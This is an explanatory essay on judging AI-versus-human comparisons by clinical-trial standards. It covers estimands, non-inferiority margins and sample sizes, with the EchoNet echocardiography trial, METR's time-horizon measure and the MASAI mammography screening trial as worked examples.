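# Comparing AI with Humans by the Standards of Clinical Trials

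## How clinical trials compare treatments, and how AI is compared with people

In studies that compare artificial intelligence (AI) with people, an AI system and human beings do the same work, such as reading a scan or fixing a software fault, and researchers measure which does it better. Such studies are the evidence for claims that an AI performs "at expert level" or "better than doctors". Medicine has faced a similar problem for much longer. To learn whether a new drug works better than an old one, researchers run clinical trials, which are experiments on patients, and for more than 75 years they have regularly assigned treatments at random. In that time they have learnt how a comparison can give a wrong answer even when everyone involved is honest, and how to guard against it.

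Research on medical AI was late to adopt these precautions. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) summarises the criticisms of this research. Most studies tested the AI on stored images outside the clinic and compared it with a few clinicians (the median was four) who could not see the patient's records or talk to the patient. The paper cites a count by the cardiologist Eric Topol, who found only seven completed randomised trials of AI assistance in real clinics.

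Four documents set out most of the rules. Two come from ICH, the body through which drug regulators and companies in Europe, Japan and the United States agree on common guidelines. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (ICH, 1998), or E9, explains how to design and analyse a trial so that neither bias nor luck decides the result. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2001), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of ICH's E10, covers what researchers should compare a new treatment with. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that the report of a finished randomised trial should contain; CONSORT stands for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. Its companion, *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), lists 34 items for the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial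 begins.

### What each part of a trial does

Suppose that 100 people with back pain take a new pill and 70 feel better a month later. This doesn't show whether the pill helped, because back pain often fades without treatment. Researchers therefore need a control arm, a second group that gets another treatment or none. According to the FDA guideline, the control arm lets them separate the effects of the treatment from those of the disease's natural course, people's expectations or other care. Patients from an earlier period can sometimes be the control arm, but only when doctors can reliably predict the course of the illness, which is unusual. When researchers compare AI with people, the people are the control arm. A test score alone has no control arm, so an AI's score of 85% doesn't show how it compares with people until people answer the same questions.

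Randomisation assigns patients to the arms of a trial by chance. It prevents selection bias, the error of crediting a treatment with a difference between groups that was there from the start. Doctors who choose the treatment themselves may give the new drug to their stronger patients, perhaps without noticing. Random assignment tends to balance the groups, even on characteristics that nobody thought to measure. Randomisation works only if the person enrolling patients cannot foresee the next assignment. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, trials that concealed the sequence of assignments poorly, or did not report how they concealed it, have found larger treatment effects than trials that concealed it well.

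Once the groups are formed, blinding keeps patients, doctors or assessors from knowing which group gets which treatment, so that their expectations don't affect what they do, report or record. According to the commentary, Benjamin Franklin was the first to use it. In the 18th century, he blindfolded people so they could not know when he was applying mesmerism, a fashionable healing technique, and showed that it was a sham. A less obvious risk is that researchers who know which group a decision will favour may decide differently about which patients to leave out of the analysis or which statistical method to use.

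The primary endpoint is the one outcome that will decide the comparison. Without it, researchers can measure many outcomes and report whichever came out well. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A trial that measures twenty unrelated outcomes, with no real effect on any, therefore has a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰). The endpoint must also be defined exactly. ICH considers even "mortality" too vague, since researchers might compare the proportion of patients alive on a certain date or the whole distribution of survival times.

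Prespecification applies the same discipline to the rest of the analysis. The researchers write down in the protocol what they will measure, how they will analyse it and when they will stop. Under ICH's rule, only the analyses planned there can confirm a claim. Analyses they think of later are exploratory and can suggest ideas for the next trial. This guards against choosing a question to fit the results, which researchers can do without meaning to. For example, a team that tests its data several times during a trial and stops at the first significant result will get false positives far more often than 5% of the time. The protocol also sets who is included in the main analysis. Under the intention-to-treat principle, this is everyone the researchers randomised, because dropping awkward cases afterwards undoes the balance that randomisation created.

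A confidence interval, finally, is the range of true values compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. It guards against mistaking luck for a real difference. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ separate cases, the usual approximation is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

If an AI gets 85 of 100 cases right and people get 80 of another 100, the AI leads by 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.5 to +15.5, so people could still be better. With 1,000 cases each and the same percentages, the interval runs from 1.7 to 8.3. These intervals account only for chance. If the people were given harder cases, the comparison would overstate the AI's lead, and adding more cases would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

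### The EchoNet trial

One trial of an AI system used all of these precautions. It concerned the left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that is pumped out with each beat. Doctors use this measurement to decide, for example, who should get an implanted defibrillator. In many hospitals, a sonographer (a heart ultrasound technician) first traces the chamber's outline on the scan at its fullest and emptiest, and a cardiologist then checks and corrects the tracing. Human tracings vary a good deal.

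A group at Stanford University had built an AI called EchoNet to do the tracing, and in 2020 published good results on stored scans. James Zou, a member of the group, said in Stanford HAI's *Proving AI in the Clinic* (2023) that such results don't show how the algorithm will perform in a clinical workflow, where some doctors might defer to an AI and others compete with it. So the group ran a trial at another hospital, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The group had trained the AI on 144,184 videos, none from Cedars-Sinai, and did not change it during the trial.

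*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and sonographer readings of heart scans that a hospital had made in the summer of 2019. Of 3,769 scans, the team excluded 274 whose images were too poor for a sonographer to trace. They randomly assigned the other 3,495, from 3,035 patients, to a first reading by the AI (1,740 scans) or by one of 25 sonographers (1,755), who had 14 years of practice on average. Ten cardiologists then reviewed the scans in their usual reporting software, each scan with one tracing and no indication of whether the AI or a sonographer had made it. To keep the cardiologists from recognizing the AI's tracings, the team let it trace only one heartbeat per scan, as a busy sonographer would.

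The primary endpoint was the change that the cardiologist made to the first reading, measured mainly as the share of scans on which the ejection fraction moved by more than 5 points. The trial tested non-inferiority, so the AI could do worse than the sonographers, but only by less than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 5 percentage points in the endpoint, which He and colleagues justified as smaller than the variation between repeated human readings of the same heart. This justification is slightly odd, because that variation is measured in points of ejection fraction and the endpoint is a share of scans. The team had expected cardiologists to correct 8% of the sonographers' readings and 5% of the AI's.

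Both guesses were far too low. The cardiologists substantially corrected 27.2% of the sonographers' readings and 16.8% of the AI's, a difference of −10.4 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −13.2 to −7.7. (The formula above gives almost exactly this interval.) The whole interval lies below the margin of +5, so the AI was non-inferior. It also lies below zero, so the AI was better on this endpoint, and the odd defence of the margin does not affect the result. The AI also saved the sonographers about two minutes a scan and the cardiologists a few seconds.

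To test the blinding, the cardiologists guessed after each scan who had made the first reading. They were right on 32.3% of scans, wrong on 24.2% and unsure on 43.4%. Bang's blinding index, the share of right guesses in an arm minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.075 in one arm and 0.088 in the other. An index of 0 means perfect blinding, and researchers usually accept anything between −0.2 and 0.2. The cardiologists had a slight idea of the source, but hardly enough to explain a difference of ten points.

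A more serious reservation about the endpoint is that a cardiologist who starts from somebody else's tracing tends to stay near it, so a low rate of correction shows agreement with a reader whom the first reading has already influenced. He and colleagues could measure this influence because each scan also had an older report by a cardiologist who had seen neither tracing. The new final readings differed from the old reports by more than 5 points on 50.1% of scans in the AI arm and 54.5% in the sonographer arm. The AI still did better, but by 4.5 percentage points instead of 10.4. More strikingly, two cardiologists differed by more than 5 points on about half of the scans.

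The trial has other limits. It took place in one hospital, on old scans, and could not show whether patients lived longer or better. It excluded scans that a sonographer could not trace, so it did not test the AI on the worst images. Corrections moved the reading across the 35% threshold for a defibrillator on 1.3% of scans in the AI arm and 3.1% in the other. This result seems closer to patients' interests, but the team added the analysis afterwards, so it is exploratory by ICH's rule.

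After the trial, FDA cleared InVision Precision LVEF, a program for estimating ejection fraction. The agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2024) gives the clearance date as 25 April 2024 and lists David Ouyang, the trial's last author, as the application's contact. In the summary that Innolitics reproduces, the program's measurement is meant to assist its intended users, sonographers and physicians, so the clearance does not extend to replacing sonographers.

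Trials have been slower to produce evidence on patient outcomes. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a 2025 systematic review, groups EchoNet with two other trials of procedures and workflow, and finds that AI saved time and effort but had no significant effect on outcomes such as major cardiovascular events. Blinding is also not yet routine. In a 2026 randomised trial of 585 examinations, listed in a later review, *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, AI measurement cut the time from 14.3 to 13.0 minutes, but the four sonographers knew when they had the AI.

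### Three kinds of study

The simplest kind of study compares AI with people, each working alone on the same sort of case. Genin and Grote call this design antagonistic. These studies can show whether an AI could replace a person on a given task, though the results may differ in a clinic. An AI for diagnosing childhood cataracts appeared to beat doctors in a study of past cases, but it was less accurate than senior consultants in a randomised trial in eye clinics.

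Other studies test whether AI helps the people who use it. Both arms consist of people, but only one arm uses the AI. Outside medicine, researchers often call this a human uplift study. The result depends on the users as much as on the software. Genin and Grote describe an experiment in which less experienced doctors gained a lot from using an AI that diagnosed skin cancer. Experienced doctors gained little, and did worse in the rare cases where they gave up a diagnosis they had been sure of because of the AI's output.

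The third comparison, between AI alone and people with AI, measures what the person still contributes. The other two comparisons cannot show this. Suppose that doctors diagnose 70 of 100 cases correctly by themselves and 80 with an AI, while the AI alone diagnoses 85 correctly. The AI beats the doctors and also helps them, but because they overrule it, they get five fewer cases right with the AI than it does alone. If the AI alone had diagnosed 75 correctly, it would still beat the doctors and help them, but the doctors would be adding five correct diagnoses to what it achieved alone.

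EchoNet is hard to classify because it makes two kinds of comparison. Its primary endpoint compares the AI's first readings with the sonographers', so it tests AI against people. The comparison with the older reports is between cardiologists who started from an AI's tracing and cardiologists who started from a colleague's. No cardiologist worked without a first reading, so the trial cannot show whether having one helps. Genin and Grote had already pointed out this gap in designs where a hidden human stands in for the AI, and suggested adding a third arm without assistance.

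### How an AI system differs from a drug

A drug sold ten years after its trial is still the same substance, but software changes, so a trial of one version is at best indirect evidence about the next. Regulators have begun to address this with the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer lists in advance the changes it may make without a new application. The FDA record for InVision's program shows no such plan. A rival product, cleared on 2 March 2026, has one, according to 510k Database's *K253593 Clarius Ejection Fraction AI* (2026).

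An AI can also repeat its work easily. A patient cannot try two treatments from the same starting condition, but an AI and a person can both read the same scan, and the AI can read it a thousand times. This makes some comparisons easier, because both sides can face identical cases. It also makes the number of attempts part of the comparison. For example, guidelines recommend measuring ejection fraction over several heartbeats, which people seldom have time to do. EchoNet could have done this on every scan, but the trial removed that advantage to preserve blinding. Researchers still need varied cases, because a thousand runs on ten scans give a precise estimate for those ten but very little information about other scans.

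The largest difference is in the comparator, because people, unlike a placebo pill, have training, equipment and pride, which can affect the result. Genin and Grote warn of the John Henry effect, named after the railway worker of legend who worked himself to death to beat a steam drill. Doctors who know that they are competing with an algorithm may try harder than usual. The right comparator also depends on local practice. When the EchoNet results came out, the French cardiologist Florian Zores, quoted by Medical Xpress (2023), called the study well conducted but thought the technology less useful in France, where cardiologists make the first assessment themselves. A French hospital would therefore need a trial that compares the AI with cardiologists.

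## Stating exactly what is being compared

The claim that EchoNet reads heart scans as well as people do means different things depending on whether those people are sonographers or cardiologists. Before collecting data, trial statisticians settle such points by writing down an estimand, a precise statement of the quantity the study will estimate. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a supplement to E9, gives the rules for doing this. It distinguishes the estimand, which researchers should choose first, from the estimator, which is the method of calculation, and the estimate, which is the resulting number.

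### The five parts of an estimand

| Part | In a drug trial | In a comparison of AI with people |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The patients the question is about | The tasks, including where they came from and which ones the researchers left out |
| Treatment | The drug and dose, and what the other arm gets | The AI system (version, tools, attempts, budget) and the people, with their own tools and time |
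| Variable | The outcome measured in each patient | The score on each task |
| Intercurrent events | A patient stops the drug or adds another | The AI refuses or runs out of time, or a person drops out |
| Summary measure | For example, the difference in average blood pressure | For example, the difference in the share of tasks solved |

In these comparisons, the population is made up of tasks instead of patients, because the AI and the people usually work on the same tasks. EchoNet's population, for example, was scans that a sonographer could trace. A claim about experts in general also needs a population of experts, and a later section covers that choice.

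The number of attempts allowed is part of the treatment, and it can greatly change the result. If an AI solves a task on 30% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The higher figure is useful only if a person or an automatic test can identify a successful attempt.

Intercurrent events need the most thought. ICH defines them as events after the start of treatment that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. They are different from missing data. An AI's refusal to answer a question is an intercurrent event and reveals something about the AI, whereas an answer lost by the researchers' server is missing data, which is a statistical problem for the researchers.

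ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each changes the question. Suppose an AI runs out of time on a programming task. A composite strategy counts the timeout as a failure. A hypothetical strategy asks how the AI would have done without the limit, and ICH insists that researchers spell out the imagined scenario. Under a "while on treatment" strategy, researchers mark only the work done before the timeout. A principal stratum strategy restricts the question to tasks that the AI would finish in time. A treatment policy strategy uses the final outcome regardless of the event. This would suit a case where a human participant asks a colleague for help and then finishes, but it cannot work when the timeout leaves nothing to mark.

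### Two meanings of "matches experts"

Suppose a firm that answers tax questions tests the claim that "the AI matches experts at this job". The AI and the firm's advisers each get one attempt at all 1,000 questions from the past year, and senior partners mark the answers right or wrong. The AI answers 900 questions, 810 of them correctly, and refuses or runs out of time on the other 100. The advisers answer all 1,000 and get 860 right, including 801 of the 900 that the AI answered.

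One estimand that fits the sentence is the difference between the AI's and the advisers' shares of correct answers across all the year's questions, with refusals and timeouts counted as wrong. The AI scores 81% and the advisers 86%, so the sentence is false. Another is the same difference among only the questions the AI would answer. On those, the AI scores 90% and the advisers 89%, so the sentence is true. The firm needs the first figure if it wants to replace its advisers, and the second if it plans to give the AI whatever it can answer and pass the rest to people.

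On the questions that the AI answered, it scored 90% and the advisers scored 89%. Comparing the AI's 90% with the advisers' overall score of 86% would make this one-point lead look like four, because the overall score includes the 100 questions that the AI skipped, of which the advisers got only 59 right. ICH warns against comparing subsets formed by what happened after treatment began, since their members may differ in other ways. Drug researchers find this problem hard to avoid, because they cannot observe which patients in the control arm would have tolerated the drug. It is easier to avoid with AI, because people can attempt the same questions that the AI answered. However, if the AI skips different questions each time, the subset will change from run to run.

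### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation, produces one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. The study used 170 tasks: 66 single steps that take people seconds, 97 software tasks of one minute to about 30 hours from a collection called HCAST, and seven eight-hour machine-learning research problems from another called RE-Bench. Each AI attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

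Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for each AI. With t for the time a task takes people, it can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, the horizon was 59 minutes, but the length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was only about 15 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 1, so the curve predicts success on about 20% of four-hour tasks.

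*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the time horizon formally, in effect as an estimand. The horizon is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which the AI's average success rate on tasks drawn from a defined distribution equals one half. The population is self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. The treatment is a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it, within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process.

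In most comparisons, people are an arm with their own success rate, but here METR uses them only to set the scale on which it places the AI. So a horizon of one hour doesn't mean that the AI matches people on one-hour tasks.

The "half" in the definition is also an average over different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It may well be almost certain to succeed, or almost certain to fail, at a particular two-hour task.

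### How METR measures human times

The time for a task is normally the geometric mean of how long the successful human attempts took. (For n attempts, this is the nth root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours.) On the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts. They give the total number of attempts as 558 for HCAST and RE-Bench in one passage and as about 460 for HCAST alone in another, so they excluded somewhere between 38% and 49%. Most of the excluded attempts were failures, but some had other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. They rated the RE-Bench tasks at eight hours each and set the bar for success at the average score of people who had worked for about that long.

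Counting only successes is like analysing only the patients who finish a course of treatment. Patients often stop because a drug isn't helping them or makes them ill, so results from the finishers tend to make the drug look better than it is. People who give up on a task are often those who would have needed longest. Suppose five engineers try a task. Three finish, in two, three and four hours, and two give up after six. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours, but if the other two would have needed more than six hours, the median for all five is four. An AI that solves half of such tasks would get a horizon of 2.9 hours under METR's rule, instead of four. The rule therefore probably biases the comparison against the AI, by making people look faster than they are.

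The size of the bias depends on why people stopped. METR paid bonuses for success and speed, and encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may skew the times, and saw people abandon tasks that seemed within their ability. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), explained that the team left out failures because failures often had irrelevant causes. He accepted that survival analysis, which can use a result such as "more than six hours", would lengthen the measured times.

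In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures, which raised the horizons by 28–47%. A five-hour horizon would become 6.4 to 7.4 hours. The doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double as new generations of models come out, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts all the horizons together without changing their growth rate. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the growth rate. METR may have introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

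An opposite bias lengthens METR's human times, because its contractors had never seen the projects before. On a few of METR's own software issues, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR thinks its human times are probably too long overall, despite the missing failures.

Kwa and colleagues also treated failure differently for the AI and for people. They examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that in half of them the model had abandoned the task too early. Those runs lowered o1's success rate, but people who gave up were left out of the calculation. This is defensible if people are used only to measure how long tasks take, but it means the time horizon can't show whether an AI is more reliable than they are. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the same human data for a different estimand, the task length up to which an AI succeeds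 more often than METR's human participants. By that measure the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% measure over the same period. The faster figure relies heavily on the human failures that METR considers uninformative, so I would not put much weight on it.

### The limits of the measure and its latest version

METR lists many limits of the horizon. It is not the time an AI can work unattended, since AI systems usually finish these tasks much faster than people. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer. A 50% success rate is too low for work where mistakes are serious or hard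 to spot, but measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

Equal steps on METR's time-horizon scale may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

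In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks to 228. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The models were the same, but the population of tasks had changed, and METR acknowledged a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones. This correction changed the estimates but not the estimand.

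Long tasks are the main difficulty in measuring newer models. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, only five had measured human times, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the original paper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

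*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest version, published on 20 November. The new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one of these tasks, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers then judged. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. The variable in such a task is a person's judgement of quality instead of an automatic pass or fail. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

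## Testing whether AI is no worse than people

Once researchers have chosen an estimand, they still have to decide which results would justify saying that an AI does as well as people. A small study can miss a real difference between the two, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not by itself justify that claim.

Suppose that people solve 40 of 50 tasks and an AI solves 34 of another 50. The AI trails by 12 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference (AI minus people) runs from −29 to +5, so the difference is not significant. If the true success rates were 80% and 68%, researchers running a study of this size would find no significant difference about seven times in ten. If they treated that result as evidence of parity, they could make a finding of parity more likely by testing fewer tasks.

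### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers reject only when their results would be very unlikely if it were true. In an ordinary comparison, the null hypothesis is that there is no difference, and researchers can rarely reject it with a small study. To show that an AI is no worse than people, researchers have to start instead from the assumption that it is worse. In the table below, p_A is the AI's true success rate, p_H is people's true success rate, and M is the margin.

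| Test | Null hypothesis | Claim to establish | Where the 95% confidence interval must lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | p_A − p_H ≤ 0 | The AI is better | Wholly above 0 |
| Non-inferiority | p_A − p_H ≤ −M | The AI is worse by less than M, if at all | Wholly above −M |
| Equivalence | p_A − p_H ≤ −M or ≥ M | The difference is less than M in either direction | Wholly between −M and M |

These are the decision rules in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft that was open for comment until May 2026. Each rule limits the chance of a false claim to 2.5%. Statisticians call the equivalence procedure "two one-sided tests" because the AI must pass both a test that it is not worse by M or more and a test that it is not better by M or more. Many researchers outside drug regulation allow a 5% chance of error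 in each test, which amounts to using a 90% interval.

With a margin of 5 points, the interval can lie in five ways against zero and the margin.

| Position of the interval | Example | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly above 0 | +1 to +7 | The AI is better than people, and therefore also non-inferior |
| Above −5, but across 0 | −3 to +4 | The AI is non-inferior, and may be slightly better or slightly worse |
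| Between −5 and 0 | −4 to −1 | The AI is non-inferior, but worse than people |
| Across both −5 and 0 | −8 to +3 | None: the AI may be better, or worse by more than the margin |
| Wholly below 0, and reaching below −5 | −9 to −2 | The AI is worse than people (and by more than the margin, if even the upper end is below −5) |

The 50-task study belongs in the fourth row. It can't support a claim of parity, or of anything else.

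A large study can easily produce the result in the third row, even though it looks contradictory. If an AI solves 78% of 10,000 tasks and people solve 80% of another 10,000, the interval for the difference runs from about −3.1 to −0.9 points. The AI is therefore worse than people, but by less than 5 points. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes this case among its examples, and notes that the drug is "actually inferior" even though it meets the standard. YHEC (2021), a health economics consultancy, recommends reporting both that the new technology is statistically inferior and that the difference is too small to matter clinically.

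"Non-inferior" is a weaker term than it sounds. Drug companies mostly use these trials where it would be unethical to give patients a placebo, and the aim is to show indirectly that the new drug works at all. The FDA warns in its guidance that a drug can meet this standard without being even nearly as effective as the older one. A firm that wants to replace its staff with an AI instead needs to know that any loss is small enough to accept, and this depends entirely on the margin.

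*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) shows how far "no significant difference" can be from equivalence. Ku checked whether the wording of the prompt affects eight AI models' scores on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools. This compares each model with itself, but the same logic applies to comparing AI with people. On 1,037 past questions, no model's scores differed significantly between three prompts. Ku then tested for equivalence within 2 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine of their equivalence tests, whereas two small models, which got about 60% of the questions right, passed none.

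This is because the interval for the difference between two prompts is wider for less accurate models. For a model that gets 60% right, it extends about 4 points either way if the model's answers under the two prompts are unrelated, so it cannot fit inside a 2-point margin. For a model that gets 99% right, it extends less than 1 point. Ku writes in the abstract that varying the prompt has no meaningful effect, which the tests support for the strongest models but not for the small ones. Ku did not run equivalence tests on the newest LSAT because its 77 questions were too few for a 2-point margin. On those questions, one small model's scores did differ significantly between prompts, ranging from 53% to 70%, but this difference disappeared on the larger set.

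### How many tasks a study needs

The number of tasks depends on two kinds of error. One is declaring an inferior AI non-inferior, which the rules above limit to 2.5%. The other is failing to recognise an AI that really is good enough. The chance of avoiding this second error is the study's power, and researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. For separate sets of tasks, the usual formula for the number in each arm is

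n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_H(1 − p_H) ] / (M + p_A − p_H)²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a one-sided error of 2.5%, and z₂ is 1.28 for a power of 90%. The success rates are the ones that the researchers expect.

Suppose that both the AI and people succeed on 80% of tasks and the margin is 5 points. The first factor is 10.5, the second is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and the denominator is 0.05² = 0.0025, so each arm needs about 1,345 tasks. Halving the margin would quadruple this number, to about 5,380. An equivalence test with the original margin would need about 1,660 per arm, because the whole interval has to fall between two limits.

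Small differences between the AI and people greatly change the number of tasks needed. If the AI is really 2 points better, 660 tasks per arm are enough. If it is 2 points worse, which is still within the margin, the study needs about 3,870 per arm, because the AI's true performance is only 3 points above the limit.

Many comparisons of AI with skilled people use far fewer tasks because the people's time is expensive. With 50 tasks per arm and the AI and the people both scoring 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 15.7 points either way, so the study can rule out only shortfalls of more than about 16 points.

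One remedy is to give both sides the same tasks. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineers and computer scientists, recommends such paired designs as a major source of statistical power. When both sides face the same task, its difficulty affects both, and only the tasks on which exactly one of them succeeds reveal a difference. If d is the share of such tasks and the true success rates are equal, the formula becomes

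n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / M²

If the AI's successes were independent of people's, d would be 0.32 and the study would again need 1,345 tasks, though both arms would now use the same tasks. Tasks that are hard for people are usually also hard for the AI. If this lowers d to 0.16, about 670 tasks are enough. In a study of 50 tasks, a d of 0.16 would mean eight tasks on which only one side succeeded. If the AI succeeded on four of these and people on the other four, the interval would extend 11 points either way instead of 16.

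Pairing therefore helps more when the AI and people fail on the same tasks. But an AI may fail on tasks that people find easy and succeed on ones they find hard. If both succeed on 80% of tasks, d could then be as high as 0.40, and a paired study would need about 1,680 tasks, more than if their successes were unrelated.

Paired data also need a paired analysis. McNemar's test, which Ku used on paired answers, counts only the tasks on which the AI and people differ. But it tests for a difference, so a non-significant result is no better evidence of parity than one from any other such test. Researchers still need a confidence interval for the paired difference and a margin to compare it with.

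Repeating the same tasks does not substitute for testing on more tasks. Krishnamachari calls counting repeated attempts as independent results "pseudoreplication" and warns that it can make confidence intervals far too narrow.

### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows what a non-inferiority test can establish and how easily people misread such a test. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could safely reduce radiologists' workload.

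Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a trial in which the hospital's image system randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to one of two arms after it was taken. In the control arm, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other arm, the AI system Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, roughly a tenth of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, and the radiologists looked at these marks after first reading the mammogram without them. The radiologists knew which arm each mammogram was in, but the women and the staff who took the images did not. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which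 arm's mammograms they would read.

The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The main hypothesis was non-inferiority, with superiority as a secondary one. The margin allowed at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI arm, and the team chose it by weighing extra cancers against the reading saved. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI arm than in the control arm (46,345 compared with 83,231). Because it saved this much reading, the AI did not need to find more cancers to be worth using.

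*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in the Lancet in January. Of the 105,915 women analysed, 53,043 were in the AI arm and 52,872 in the control arm. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI arm (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control arm (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

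For a ratio, equality is 1 instead of 0, and here a lower ratio is better for the AI. The 20% margin becomes a limit of 1.2. The upper end of the interval is 1.18, which is below 1.2, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. Because 1.18 is above 1, the trial did not show that AI-supported screening was better. This result matches the second row in the table of five positions.

The result was close. By the usual approximation for a ratio, which reproduces the published interval, two more interval cancers in the AI arm would have raised the upper end of the interval to 1.21, and the trial would have missed its margin. It would also have missed the margin if both arms had had 93 interval cancers, with an upper end of about 1.33. The trial included more than 100,000 women, but the precision of the ratio depends on the number of interval cancers, and there were only 175. At these rates, a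 trial of two equally good methods would have had only about a one in four chance of showing non-inferiority. Lång and colleagues had planned for at least 80% power, which is hard to explain unless they expected clearly fewer interval cancers with AI. The European Medicines Agency says that doubts about whether the comparator performed as expected matter especially in borderline cases like this one.

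Most of the coverage instead reported a 12% reduction, as in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The Lancet's own press text, published by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), also says that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the head of a breast imaging unit calls the 12% a clinically relevant improvement.

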